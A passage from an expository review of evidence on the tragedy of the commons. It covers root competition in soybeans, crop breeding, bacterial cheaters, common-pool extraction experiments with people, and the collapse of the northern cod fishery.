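Plants whose roots overlap share the nutrients in the soil. *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* (Gersani, Brown and colleagues, 2001) modelled a plant that adds roots until growing another unit would use up as much as the plant gains from the nutrients it brings in. In shared soil, some of the nutrients that new roots take would otherwise have gone to the neighbour, so each plant grows more roots than is best for both. *Root tragedy of the commons* (Cabal, 2022) reconstructed the model with numbers that reproduce its original results. In this reconstruction, a plant with its own soil grows 2.62 units of root, which is also the best amount per plant for a group. Two plants sharing twice the soil grow 3.02 units each, and ten sharing ten times the soil grow 3.40 each.

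To test the model, Gersani and colleagues grew soybeans in a glasshouse, either alone or in pairs that shared twice the space and nutrients. Each plant therefore had the same resources on average. The plants differed as follows:

| | Own soil | Shared soil |
|---|---|---|
| Seed pods per plant | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight of a seed (grams) | 0.205 | 0.195 |
| Seed per plant (grams) | 3.3 | 2.6 |

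Plants that shared soil grew 85% more root than solitary plants and about 23% less seed, while total plant weight was the same. They had diverted growth from seeds to roots, as the model predicts. In Cabal's version of the model, roots increase by only 15%, but those numbers are illustrative. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect and provides little evidence about its size.

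### The dispute over soil volume

Two soybeans that share a double portion of soil can each send roots into twice the volume that a solitary plant has, and they may grow more roots simply because they have more room. This is hard to control for, because giving the solitary plant the double volume also gives it either twice the nutrients or the same amount at half the concentration, and both changes affect root growth.

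*Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* (Semchenko, Hutchings and John, 2007) tested the objection on oats. Two plants grew in each pot with a plastic partition, a mesh partition or nothing between them. Half the pots contained activated carbon to soak up the substances that roots release. Plants did equally well with and without root competition, so there was no tragedy. Roots were stunted in pots with partitions, apparently because roots in a confined space inhibit their own growth with those substances. Semchenko and colleagues concluded that comparisons like those of Gersani and colleagues may reflect this inhibition, together with poor placement of roots in the larger shared space. *Above- and below-ground competition cues elicit independent responses* (2007) found that soybeans with root neighbours grew more without any loss of seed production.

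Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, tried to hold both nutrients and volume constant. Each plant had its own 4.5 litres of growing medium in a divided pot. Half the pots were divided by a nylon mesh that stopped roots but let water and nutrients through, and half by an impermeable plastic film. With 12 pairs of plants in each treatment, soybeans showed no difference in roots or seeds. Sunflowers next to a mesh were smaller overall, and their roots were, if anything, lighter.

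Cabal argues that this design cannot detect the tragedy. Two identical plants on either side of a mesh draw down the nutrients equally, so no concentration difference forms to move nutrients across, and neither plant loses any to the other. The mesh does let chemical signals through, so in Cabal's view Chen and colleagues showed only that soybeans do not react to a neighbour's signals. Chen and colleagues concede that slow diffusion may have left the soil only partly shared.

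Cabal also defends the original experiment, in which the solitary soybean served to show the best root density. Two plants sharing twice the soil volume could have grown roots at that density and produced as much seed as two solitary plants. They produced less, so Cabal concludes that they grew too many roots, whatever prompted the growth. This is a good answer to the charge that the comparison is meaningless, but it assumes that the solitary plants grew close to the best amount of root, and it does not rule out that poor root placement caused some of the loss in seed.

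The theory does not require plants to detect one another, because a plant that responds only to nutrients will overproduce roots when a neighbour depletes those nutrients. *Root responses to neighbouring plants in common bean* found something like this sensitivity. The concentration of phosphorus strongly affected how much the beans invested in roots, while neither the presence of a neighbour nor the volume of soil did. *Neighbour presence, not identity, influences root and shoot allocation in pea* found a different response in peas, which put less into their roots when they had neighbours below ground, even though they could reach up to five times as much soil.

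Chen and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists oats, wild pansy, big bluestem and field mustard as species whose root growth followed the supply of nutrients regardless of neighbours. Studies of peas, common beans and soybeans disagree. This may be because they used different varieties, since breeders select for yield, or because the roots mixed more thoroughly in some experiments than in others. Some plants therefore plausibly overuse soil with their roots in some conditions, but two decades of experiments have not shown that plants generally do.

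### Height and crop breeding

Competition for light, in which plants grow tall and produce fewer seeds as a result, is easier to observe. Rankin and colleagues point out that one plant losing is not enough to make this competition a tragedy. If a tall plant captured all the light and produced as much as two plants could have without competing, the group would have lost nothing. The group loses because plants use material to grow tall, and Rankin and colleagues cite evidence that populations of tall plants are less productive.

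Farmers have an interest in ending this competition because they harvest the whole field. But breeders can unknowingly make it worse. Suppose short wheat plants yield 10 grams of grain each and tall ones yield 8 when the two types grow in separate plots. In a mixed plot, tall plants yield 11 grams and short ones 6. A breeder who picks the best individuals from the mixed plot will choose tall plants and end up with a field that yields 8 grams per plant, instead of the 10 grams they would get by comparing the separate plots and choosing short plants.

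*Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* (2026) describes how conventional cereal breeding can favour plants that invest heavily in competition. This happens if breeders select individual plants in dense stands during the early stages, before they consider the yield of whole plots. The paper proposes selecting the best-performing groups in each generation instead. This should work if plants differ genetically in how much seed they give up for competitive growth, but the gain depends on how much of that variation remains.

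During the Green Revolution of the twentieth century, breeders adopted dwarf rice and wheat, which yielded more at least partly because short plants take less light from one another, according to *Uncovering the genetic basis of competitiveness and the potential for cooperation* (2025). A few genes with large effects caused the dwarfism. Nobody knows how much variation in competitiveness remains beyond such obvious traits, so the paper proposes measuring competitiveness itself in many genotypes and then locating the genes behind it.

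*Breeding in winter wheat (Triticum aestivum L.) can be further progressed* (2025) used an index of how strongly shoots compete to compare 200 genotypes of winter wheat. Modern genotypes appeared to be more cooperative, which may have contributed to breeders' success without their noticing. The study did not establish which traits are responsible. *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat* (2025) found that sowing several varieties together reduced competition between young roots when water and nutrients were scarce. Breeders and farmers can thus influence crops roughly as an outside authority influences fishers, by changing which behaviour gets passed on.

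### Cheating on a shared product

When food runs out, cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather in groups of tens of thousands and build fruiting bodies. A small minority become spores that can survive the famine, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes mutants that exploit this arrangement, making few spores by themselves but more than their share in mixed groups.

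In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer put mixtures of cooperating bacteria and mutant cheaters through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. In some mixtures, cheaters spread until the group could no longer form enough spores, and the whole population died out. In others, the cheaters persisted. The extinctions are a laboratory case of a collapsing tragedy, caused by the mutants' short-term success. Because joint spore production failed, the experiment is better evidence for the dangers of free riding on a public good than for the depletion of a shared resource such as a pasture.

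Yeast provides a milder example. Some strains secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits table sugar into glucose and fructose, and others consume these sugars without spending resources to make the enzyme. *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) found that a population with some non-producers can grow more than one in which every cell makes the enzyme. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (Allen and Nowak, 2013) discusses other work on yeast in which cooperators and cheaters either coexisted or collapsed, depending on their starting mix. These dynamics resemble the models with several stable outcomes.

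Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, show why collapse can be unavoidable. Their result is a mathematical proof and not an experiment. A chemostat is a vessel into which fresh medium flows constantly while old medium and cells wash out at a rate D. In the model, cells can use the incoming nutrient only after an enzyme has processed it. Cheaters grow at a rate F, which rises with the amount of processed nutrient. Cooperators take up just as much but spend part of it on the enzyme, so they grow at only qF, where q is a fraction below 1. The two populations then change at the rates

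cooperators: qF − D  
cheaters: F − D.

Suppose q is 0.8, so that cooperators grow at 0.8 times the cheaters' rate, F. When F equals the washout rate, D, the number of cheaters stays constant and cooperators decline at a rate of 0.2D. If F is high enough to keep the number of cooperators constant, cheaters multiply. The ratio of cooperators to cheaters therefore falls as long as there is processed nutrient to consume, until the enzyme runs short and both die out. The proof holds however few cheaters are present at the start. Without cheaters, cooperators can survive indefinitely if they start with enough enzyme or processed nutrient.

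The proof assumes perfect mixing, which favours cheaters. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (2025) simulated cells that can stick together in a film. It ran 100,000 simulations with settings under which cooperators survived alone. After cheaters arrived, only 56 ended in collapse, while cheaters disappeared in 13.1% and coexisted with cooperators in 74.2%. Like the proof, this result is theoretical, and the percentages depend on the range of settings simulated, but the outcomes differ greatly from those in the chemostat.

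In experiments, mixing affects whether cheaters spread. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* also builds fruiting bodies, and one of its cheater mutants severely damages cooperation when relatedness within groups is low but does not spread when it is high. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) tested extreme segregation in engineered *E. coli*. Cells of one strain die when they meet an antibiotic and release an enzyme that breaks it down, while cheaters release none. The self-sacrificing strain succeeded when the bacteria were separated into groups that each grew from one or two cells, because groups founded only by cheaters had no protection.

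Passing a population repeatedly through a very small number of cells has a similar effect, because it removes cheaters from most groups. In earlier experiments, such bottlenecks selected for biofilms and multicellular development. But most of these experiments tracked only one or a few of an organism's social traits, according to *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* (2026). A bottleneck that preserves one kind of cooperation may not preserve the others.

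### Policing

In insect colonies where workers eat each other's eggs, selfish reproduction does the colony little or no harm. Rankin and colleagues contrast this policing with cases where it fails. *Melipona* colonies raise too many queens and cannot police their brood, and the Cape honey bee workers whose egg-laying destroys colonies evade policing. The pattern fits the theory of sanctions, but comparing species that differ in many other ways gives weaker evidence than an experiment.

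Bacteria can also evolve ways to suppress cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024) reports that after cheaters had exploited *Myxococcus* for a long time in the laboratory, a cooperating strain emerged that suppressed them, probably by producing an inhibitor. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cooperators release cyanide, and cheaters lack the enzyme that would break it down. This may ease the problem of second-order free riding, because a cell that stops cooperating also loses its protection from the cyanide. Sanctions also occur between species, as when legumes detect how much the bacteria in their roots contribute and punish those that contribute less. These responses only have to lower the cheater's reproduction and don't require intentions.

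### Collapses that nobody sees

Laboratory experiments can show that selection for overuse or cheating is possible, but not how often it ruins natural populations. Surveys of living populations can greatly underestimate this risk because they miss the populations that have already collapsed. Suppose that half of 1,000 populations are prone to collapse, each with a 10% chance of collapsing in any year. After 30 years, about 21 of those 500 would remain. Only 4% of the surviving populations would then be prone to collapse, which could make overuse seem rarely dangerous.

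Surviving species are also a biased sample in another way. Rankin and colleagues expect them to have good defences against the cheaters that arise most often, since populations without such defences have died out. In social amoebae, for example, some cheating mutations also prevent the cell from forming spores, so the mutations cannot spread. Researchers who find restraint in such a species may mistake the result of past extinctions for a general tendency. If evolutionary suicide, the extinction through adaptation that theory predicts, occurs in nature, it would leave behind species that show this restraint.

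Studies of wild microbes can show whether the conditions for a tragedy of the commons exist in nature. *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* reports that fruiting bodies of *Myxococcus* collected from soil contain strains with severe defects, some of which exploit their groupmates. Cheating therefore occurs outside the laboratory, yet these groups persist. Local structure may keep cheaters in check, or groups may collapse regularly and be replaced by others, but a sample taken on one day cannot distinguish between these explanations.

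Researchers can watch a collapse in a closed laboratory system. *Rapid evolution in necromass use under resource limitation reduces persistence* (2026) describes an experiment that kept *E. coli* alive for 60 days in sealed vessels, where the bacteria lived by recycling dead cells. The researchers expected these adapted bacteria to sustain communities with algae for longer, since better recycling should release more nutrients, but the communities collapsed sooner. The experiment shows that adaptation to scarcity can shorten the life of the system the bacteria depend on. It does not show a greedy strain displacing a restrained one, because the bacteria had adapted in the absence of algae. To learn how often such collapses happen outside sealed vessels, researchers would have to follow many natural populations from the start and count the ones that vanish.

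## Laboratory experiments with people

Unlike bacteria and soybeans, people can make promises and scold one another. An experimenter can let one group talk and prevent another from doing so, which would be hard to arrange in a fishing village. Experiments with people can therefore test the theory of agreements and sanctions as well as the prediction that users left to themselves take too much.

### The extraction game with real money

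The standard design comes from *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992). In each round, eight students at computer terminals receive 10 tokens each and divide them between two investments. A token in the safe investment earns 5 units of laboratory money. The other investment is a common pool, which pays out 23X − 0.25X² if the group puts in X tokens. Each participant's share of this payout is proportional to the tokens he or she put in. After each round the participants learn the group's total but not who invested what. The game typically lasts 20 rounds or more.

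A token in the pool earns 18 − 0.25X more than a token in the safe investment, so the game has the same structure as the fishing ground, with different numbers. The efficient level is 36 tokens, the Nash level is 64 (8 from each participant), and the zero-profit level is 72.

| Tokens in the pool | Payout per token | Group's gain over the safe investment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 260 |
| 36 | 14 | 324 |
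| 64 | 7 | 128 |
| 72 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 3 | −160 |
| 200 | −27 | −6,400 |

In a second version, each participant receives 25 tokens. The three predicted levels stay the same, but the group can now put up to 200 tokens into the pool instead of 80, so it can do itself far more damage.

The sums at stake are small. *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource* (Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, 2014) reports that 100 units were worth a dollar in the 10-token version and 50 cents in the other version. With 10 tokens, a participant earned about 90 cents a round at the efficient level and 66 cents at the Nash level.

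### Groups that cannot talk

Groups that could not communicate overused the pool, as the theory predicts. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports that the 10-token groups earned 37% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 40% at the Nash level. The 25-token groups earned −3%, slightly less than if they had left the pool alone. Their losses were worst in the early rounds, and they later moved closer to the Nash prediction.

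The theory matched the behavior of groups but not of their individual members. Few participants ever invested the predicted 8 tokens. Instead, people invested more and more until the return collapsed, cut back, and started again when it recovered. Many said afterwards that, as a rule of thumb, they had invested more whenever a token in the pool had earned over 5 in the previous round and less whenever it had earned under 5. Some in the 10-token groups invested all their tokens as soon as the return passed 5.

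Gordon's boats follow the same logic, whose equilibrium is the zero-profit level of 72. In 1997 Peter Deadman ran a copy of the experiment with artificial players programmed with several such rules, and they produced the same pulsing. With 10 tokens each they performed near the Nash level, and with 25 they earned close to nothing, as the students had. The main results can be reproduced with players that neither calculate best replies nor have any feelings about the other players.

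### Extraction above the Nash level

Some groups took even more than the Nash level. *Appropriating the Commons* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2002) lists group totals for the last round, when players have no future rounds to consider. The three 10-token groups invested 60, 63 and 70 tokens, and the three 25-token groups invested 63, 64 and 78. A group that invests 78 tokens loses 117 units.

Atzenhoffer proposed that such results arise because users copy the highest earner. In his model, copying leads to 72 tokens, which fits the data. But the model cannot explain these particular experiments, because participants saw only the group's total and so could not tell who the highest earner was. At most they could work out the average of the other seven and follow that.

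Error explains part of the pattern. Someone who chooses at random puts in 5 tokens on average in the 10-token version and 12.5 in the 25-token version, so group totals would be 40 and 100. Confusion should therefore lead to restraint with 10 tokens and heavy overuse with 25. This fits the 25-token groups' poor early results and their improvement with practice, but not the 10-token group that finished at 70.

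Pulsing also lowers a group's average earnings even when its average investment stays the same. A group that alternates between 54 and 74 tokens invests 64 on average, but it gains 243 in one round and loses 37 in the next. Its average gain is 32% of the maximum, compared with 40% if it invested 64 tokens every round. Low earnings alone are therefore weak evidence that a group's average investment exceeded the Nash level.

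Falk and colleagues favour rivalry as the explanation. They assume that many people dislike earning less than others and, to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. Suppose seven participants each put in 9 tokens. The eighth maximises his own gain by putting in 5, which earns him 5 units while the others gain 9 each. If he also puts in 9, the total reaches 72 and nobody gains anything. He gives up 5 units to close a gap of 4, as someone with a strong enough dislike of earning less than others would. Falk and colleagues call this revenge.

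The model of rivalry implies that it can only rarely push use above the Nash level of 64. Such overuse can be an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike only if every member of the group dislikes being behind, since a single member who cares only about money brings the group back to 64. If a quarter of people are purely selfish, only about one in ten groups of eight has no such member. Two of the six groups finished above 64, but six groups are too few to show whether rivalry contributed. The rules of thumb that participants described, together with the larger room for error, account for most of what the experimenters saw.

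### Talk without enforcement

After ten rounds of the basic game, the experimenters let some groups talk before each round. The participants met face to face, agreed on an investment and returned to their terminals to decide in private. Nobody enforced the agreement, and anyone who broke it remained anonymous. If players care only about money, such discussion does not change how much they invest.

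Ostrom reports that the 10-token groups earned close to 100% of the maximum and that participants invested more than agreed in only 19 of 368 decisions. The 25-token groups' earnings rose to 62% of the maximum, with a defection rate of 13%. When total investment was too high, participants scolded the unknown culprit. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks were often enough to make the offender keep to the agreement again.

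The difference between the versions reflects how much a cheat can take. If all eight players agree on 5 tokens each and keep to it, each gains 40 units a round. With a limit of 10 tokens, a cheat can gain 67.5, leaving the others with 34 each. With a limit of 25, a cheat does best with 18 tokens, gaining 85.5 and leaving the others with 24 each. A cap on effort therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, as limits on engine size might among fishers.

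Falk and colleagues explain the effect of talking by conditional cooperation, the willingness of many people to hold back if others do. In their example, two users earn 10 each if both show restraint and 5 each if neither does, and a lone overuser earns 15. Someone who feels bad about taking advantage of a partner may value that 15 at only 9. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint, while overuse remains the best reply to overuse. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, and talking can settle which of the two outcomes the users expect.

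The medium of communication and the size of the group may also matter. Buckley and colleagues compared these results with those of an experiment in which groups of 12 could talk only in a computer chat room, and total effort still converged to the Nash level. That experiment also used a different payoff function, so it does not isolate the effect of the chat room. But Ostrom's review of social dilemma experiments in general also found much less cooperation when people exchanged promises through computer terminals than when they met in person, perhaps because typed reproaches are easy to send and easy to ignore.

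### Fines

To test sanctions, the experimenters used the 25-token version, where defection had been the greater problem. They now reported every participant's investment, and after ten rounds they let participants pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents. In theory, selfish players never pay, but the students paid often, and more often when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to it.

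| Rules, with 25 tokens each | Share of the greatest gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% or 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussion | 62% or 73% | – |
| Fines imposed by the experimenter | 39% | Gain wiped out |
| One discussion, then imposed fines | 85% | 69% |
| Fines adopted by the group | 93% | Little lower, since few defected |
| Group that declined to adopt fines | 56% | – |

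Where the table gives two figures, the lower comes from Ostrom's 1998 summary and the higher from Falk and colleagues, who quote a 1994 book on the same experiments. The two accounts probably average over different rounds, but the ranking is the same in both.

Fines alone brought little net benefit. At 39% of the maximum, the whole group gains only about 126 units a round, and one large fine cancels most of that. The same fines worked much better after a single discussion, presumably because everyone then knew what counted as an offence.

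The best results came from groups that wrote their own rules. The experimenters recalled people who had already played with and without fines, and let them decide whether to have fines, how large, and how much each member should invest. Four of six groups adopted such a system, earned 93% and had a defection rate of 4%. The other two earned 56%, with a defection rate of 42%. Ostrom takes this as evidence that users can govern themselves. The results do show that some groups can, but not how much the rules contributed, because the groups chose whether to adopt a system. The four that managed to agree on one might have been more cooperative even without it.

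Ostrom reports that people in the laboratory penalized individuals and tended to fine them too much. Nobody punished a cheat by permanently giving up restraint, as users do in the theory of repeated games.

Later experiments confirm the value of talk but cast doubt on fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested punishment in a game with curved payoffs, as in the extraction game. Fines raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not participants could talk, and talk alone was significantly more effective. In 2010 Marco Janssen, Ostrom and two colleagues published an experiment in which groups moved around a screen in real time to collect tokens, which regrew faster where other tokens remained nearby. Participants again paid to punish, but this increased the harvest only when they could also talk. In both experiments, as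 in 1992, punishment without an agreement achieved little. The results differ on whether punishment adds anything to an agreement, and nobody has identified which difference in design is responsible.

### A stock that carries over

Each round of the token game starts afresh. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, made the stock in each round depend on how much the group had extracted in the round before. In their model, selfish users preserve the resource indefinitely in equilibrium if it regrows fast enough, so a dilemma arises only at lower regrowth rates, where they deplete it.

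Fast regrowth can remove the conflict between individual and group interests. As a simplified case, suppose four people will split the next round's pool equally. If a unit left in the pool grows to five, the person who left it gets back 1.25, so even a selfish person does better by leaving it. If the unit only doubles, that person gets back 0.5 and does better by taking it now.

Before the game, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured how willing each participant was to lose money by following a rule that had nothing to do with the resource. In their earlier version of the task, participants steer a figure past red traffic lights on a screen and lose money for every second they wait for green. Participants range from those who walk straight through to those who wait at every light.

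The resource survived only if it regrew fast enough and the group contained enough rule-followers. This contradicts the model's prediction that fast regrowth alone would sustain it. The working-paper version adds that groups manage the resource better when the experimenter puts people of the same type together. Grouping people this way corresponds to relatedness in Frank's model.

The traffic-light task comes before the extraction game, so what happened to the resource cannot have influenced the task's results. However, the task may measure patience as well as respect for rules, because a patient person finds it easier to wait at a red light and also has more reason to leave fish in the water. In *Why people follow rules* (2025), Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo reported that between 55% and 70% of participants in large online experiments obeyed an arbitrary, costly rule,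 although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt nobody. If that holds among people who share a resource, many groups will contain the rule-followers that Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found necessary, but the number will vary between groups.

### Punishment in public-goods games

Most of the evidence on costly punishment comes from public-goods games, in which people contribute instead of extracting. In an experiment published in 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had the same participants play with and without punishment. According to Falk and colleagues, most people contributed almost nothing by the final round without punishment, whereas 82.5% contributed everything they had when they could punish one another. Low contributions are typical without punishment. In 12 studies with 1,042 participants, 73% contributed nothing in the last round.

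Fehr and Gächter's second experiment, published in 2002, removed the most obvious selfish motive for punishing. Participants played in groups of four and never met the same person twice, so a punisher could not benefit if the offender behaved better later. Each had 20 tokens. A token contributed to the project paid 0.4 to every member, and a token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 32. A free rider among three full contributors gets 44 and leaves them with 24 each. Spending four tokens to punish the free rider cancels the 12 he gained by not contributing. Over six rounds, 84% of the participants punished at least once, and about three quarters of all punishments were imposed by above-average contributors on below-average ones.

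Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment because others benefit from it. The enforcers in Sethi and Somanathan's model punish in this way, and the frequency of such punishment makes the model more plausible. The punishers may not be altruists, though. The inequality model of Falk and colleagues predicts punishment only where it narrows the gap in earnings between punisher and offender. But in an experiment where punishment cost the punisher as much as the target, leaving the gap unchanged, 46.8% of cooperators still punished defectors, seemingly because they wanted them to lose money.

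Public-goods games differ from extraction games in three ways that limit what they can show about a commons. In a public-goods game, contributing nothing is the most profitable choice for each player whatever the others do, whereas in the extraction game the most profitable choice depends on the others. Everyone in a public-goods game can also see that contributing everything is best for the group. In the extraction game the best total investment, 36 tokens out of a possible 200, takes some working out, so a participant who sees someone invest 7 tokens may not know whether that is too many. Finally, a public-goods group that fails completely keeps its tokens, while an extraction group can lose money.

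Framing the choice as taking or giving seems to matter less. In *Bosses and Kings* (2011), Cox, Ostrom and Walker compared common-pool games, in which people take from a shared fund, with public-goods games, in which they give to one. In 2013, they and Vjollca Sadiraj reported on pairs of these games with identical payoffs. Groups did about equally well in both games when all members had the same power, but worse in the taking game when some members had more power than others. The difference between results in the common-pool and public-goods literatures probably comes more from the mathematics of the extraction game than from people's attitudes to taking.

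### Punishment of cooperators

Some participants punish people who cooperate. In the 1992 experiments, participants imposed a few fines on people who had invested less than the others. Ostrom describes these fines as "blind revenge" by people who had been fined themselves and suspected the low investors of fining them. Falk and colleagues also mention error as a possible cause.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the public-goods game with punishment in 16 cities around the world and published the results in 2008. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, participants rarely punished anyone who had contributed more than they had. In Muscat and Athens, they punished high contributors about as much as free riders, and the opportunity to punish did little to increase cooperation. Punishment of high contributors was more common where surveys showed weaker norms of civic cooperation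 and less trust in the rule of law. The participants in every city were mostly students, which makes the cities comparable but leaves open how older people there would behave.

Models such as Sethi and Somanathan's assume that enforcers punish only defectors. Fines on cooperators are a problem for these models because they reduce the advantage of restraint. Whether punishment benefits a group therefore depends on what its members regard as an offence, and experimenters cannot set that themselves.

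### Students and people who live from a resource

Economists have run the extraction game in villages whose residents fish, gather firewood or collect shellfish. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis did so in rural Colombia, in a study published in 2000. They gave some groups a weakly enforced extraction limit and let others talk. The limit should have raised earnings even among selfish users. Villagers under the limit held back at first but gradually became more self-interested, and they ended up worse off than those who had only talked. The outside rule seems to have displaced their concern for the group without posing an effective threat.

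Cardenas reached a more favourable view of weak rules in 2011, after sessions with about a thousand villagers and students. Participants reduced their extraction by more than the expected fine could explain, and some responded even to a rule with no penalty. The earlier and later findings need not conflict, since people may at first follow a rule because it states what is right, then stop following it when they see others break it.

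Villagers generally take less from a shared resource than theory predicts for selfish users. Maria Alejandra Vélez, Stranlund and James Murphy found this in three regions of Colombia in 2009, though villagers still took more than the efficient amount. Their data best fitted a model in which people balance their own gain against a wish to do what others do.

Differences in experimental design make it hard to tell whether people who depend on a resource are more careful with it than students. In several of the Colombian experiments listed by Buckley and colleagues, five participants chose an effort from 1 to 8, where 1 was the efficient choice and 8 was the Nash prediction. Nobody could exceed the Nash prediction, so every mistake looked like restraint. Random choices would average 4.5, halfway between selfishness and full cooperation, whereas in the 25-token student game they produce overuse.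 A fair comparison needs villagers and students to play the same game, and must allow for differences in age, schooling and how well group members know one another.

*A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (2011), by Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt, provides better evidence that laboratory games reflect behaviour outside the laboratory. It covers fishers and shrimp catchers at a lake in Brazil. Those who contributed more in a public-goods game used nets and traps with larger holes, which let young animals escape, as did those who showed more patience in a separate test. These are correlations, but they link choices over small sums to the equipment people use to earn their living.

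### Stakes, time and observers

A student gains about 28 cents by breaking an agreement in the 10-token game, whereas a skipper may gain a season's income. Ostrom argues that larger payoffs leave the broad patterns unchanged, and cites an experiment in Indonesia in which most participants offered their partner 40% to 50% of a sum worth three months' wages. But that was a game about dividing money, and the partner could reject a low offer and leave both with nothing. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether eight people would keep a promise when breaking it paid three months' wages. Diekert warns that cooperation may be harder to establish when the stakes are higher, and no extraction experiment described here rules that out.

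Short experiments distort the results. Participants know that the session will end, which weakens any threat based on the future. Across public-goods games of 10, 40 and 60 rounds, cooperation declined more slowly in the longer ones. Short games also exaggerate the cost of punishment, because groups pay most of it early, while they are still establishing that free riding does not pay. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton extended a public-goods game from 10 rounds to 50 and found that groups that could punish then earned more than groups that could not, even after subtracting the cost. Groups in the extraction game with imposed fines might also do better over more rounds. A real fishery, however, may not survive the early phase.

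Participants also know that a researcher is recording their choices, which probably makes them behave better than they would when fishing unobserved at night. Other features of the laboratory have the opposite effect, since most choices are anonymous and the students need never meet again, whereas a villager who overfishes has to face his neighbours.

These distortions affect the level of cooperation more than they affect the differences between treatments, because groups that talk and groups that do not face the same stakes, time limit and observer. The effect of face-to-face talk in the extraction game is therefore the most credible result, especially since it is large and other teams have replicated it. The 93% figure for groups with their own fines deserves much less weight as a forecast, because it comes from four groups of students who knew the payoff formula exactly, could see what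 each member had taken and used a pool that refilled completely every round.

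## Evidence from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador show what happens when fleets keep taking more than the fish replace.

### The collapse of the northern cod

*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a paper for Canada's Parliament, put the yearly catch of northern cod off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland at about 250,000 tonnes in the century before 1950. Large European trawlers then arrived, and the fishery beyond coastal waters was open access. The catch reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 139,000 by 1978.

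The fishing nations introduced a quota in 1973, but it was too high to restrict anyone. In 1977 Canada took control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles, shut out most foreign ships and set much lower quotas, which it raised as the stock seemed to recover. Emery gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | Quota | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 657 | 372 |
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 |
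| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |

Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, and some 19,000 fishers and plant workers needed emergency payments.

Open access and excessive quotas depleted the stock at different times. The total weight of fish old enough to spawn fell from about 1.6 million tonnes in the early 1960s to 400,000 in 1988 and to between 72,000 and 110,000 in 1992. About four fifths of the loss had happened by 1988, and most of that dates from the years of open access, since the stock grew for some years after 1977. The spawning stock then fell by roughly three quarters in four years, while Canada controlled the waters that held 95% to 97% of the fish.

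Schijns, Froese and colleagues (2021), in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, fitted a model of the stock to catches since 1508. They estimated that the fishery could have yielded about 200,000 tonnes a year indefinitely if fishing effort had levelled off in the 1980s. Actual catches from 1982 to 1990 averaged 239,000 tonnes a year. If the model is right, open access had depleted the stock by 1977, and the quotas then caused it to collapse instead of recovering.

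The quotas were too high partly because scientists had overestimated the stock. In 1989 they cut their estimate to two thirds of the 1987 figure. A review panel under Leslie Harris explained that better boats, nets and fish-finding equipment had hidden how much effort went into each tonne caught. If catchability doubles while the stock halves, crews catch the same amount for the same effort and notice no change.

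The government also set quotas above the scientific advice. In January 1989 its scientists recommended 125,000 tonnes, but the minister chose 235,000 to "minimize job losses", and the fleets took 253,000. The quota allowed 110,000 of the 128,000 tonnes caught above the recommended level, so the pressure to overfish now acted mainly through the negotiations over the quota. The Harris panel pointed out that everyone with a fishing licence expects enough fish to live on, and that every loan for a new boat requires larger landings to repay it. Schijns and colleagues add that Canada had subsidised the building of its own fleet.

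Some open access remained because foreign ships could still fish just outside the 200-mile limit, on a part of the Grand Bank called the Nose. According to Emery, they took about 24% of the catch in 1986, 10% in 1988 and 29% in 1991. This fishing made the collapse worse, but Canada could have allowed for it by setting lower quotas for its own fleet.

Water temperatures were also below normal in 1991 and seals had multiplied, and Rose (2000) thought the cod would need a better environment to recover. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman compared 20 cod stocks in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* and found that fishing was very heavy in the years before the collapses, but that poor survival of the young did not precede the years with the fewest spawning fish. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (1997), they found that young cod died at high rates wherever adults did, in all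 six Canadian stocks they examined. One would expect this if crews threw small fish overboard, and such fish never appear in catch statistics.

Researchers still dispute how much the stock can yield. Schijns and colleagues put the yearly catch from the sixteenth century to the 1950s at 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes. The reply *Comment on “Five centuries of cod catches in eastern Canada”* (2022) puts the eighteenth-century average at 400,000 tonnes, with a peak of 600,000 in 1788. If the higher figures are right, either the sea once supported far larger catches than the model allows, or sailing ships were already depleting the stock.

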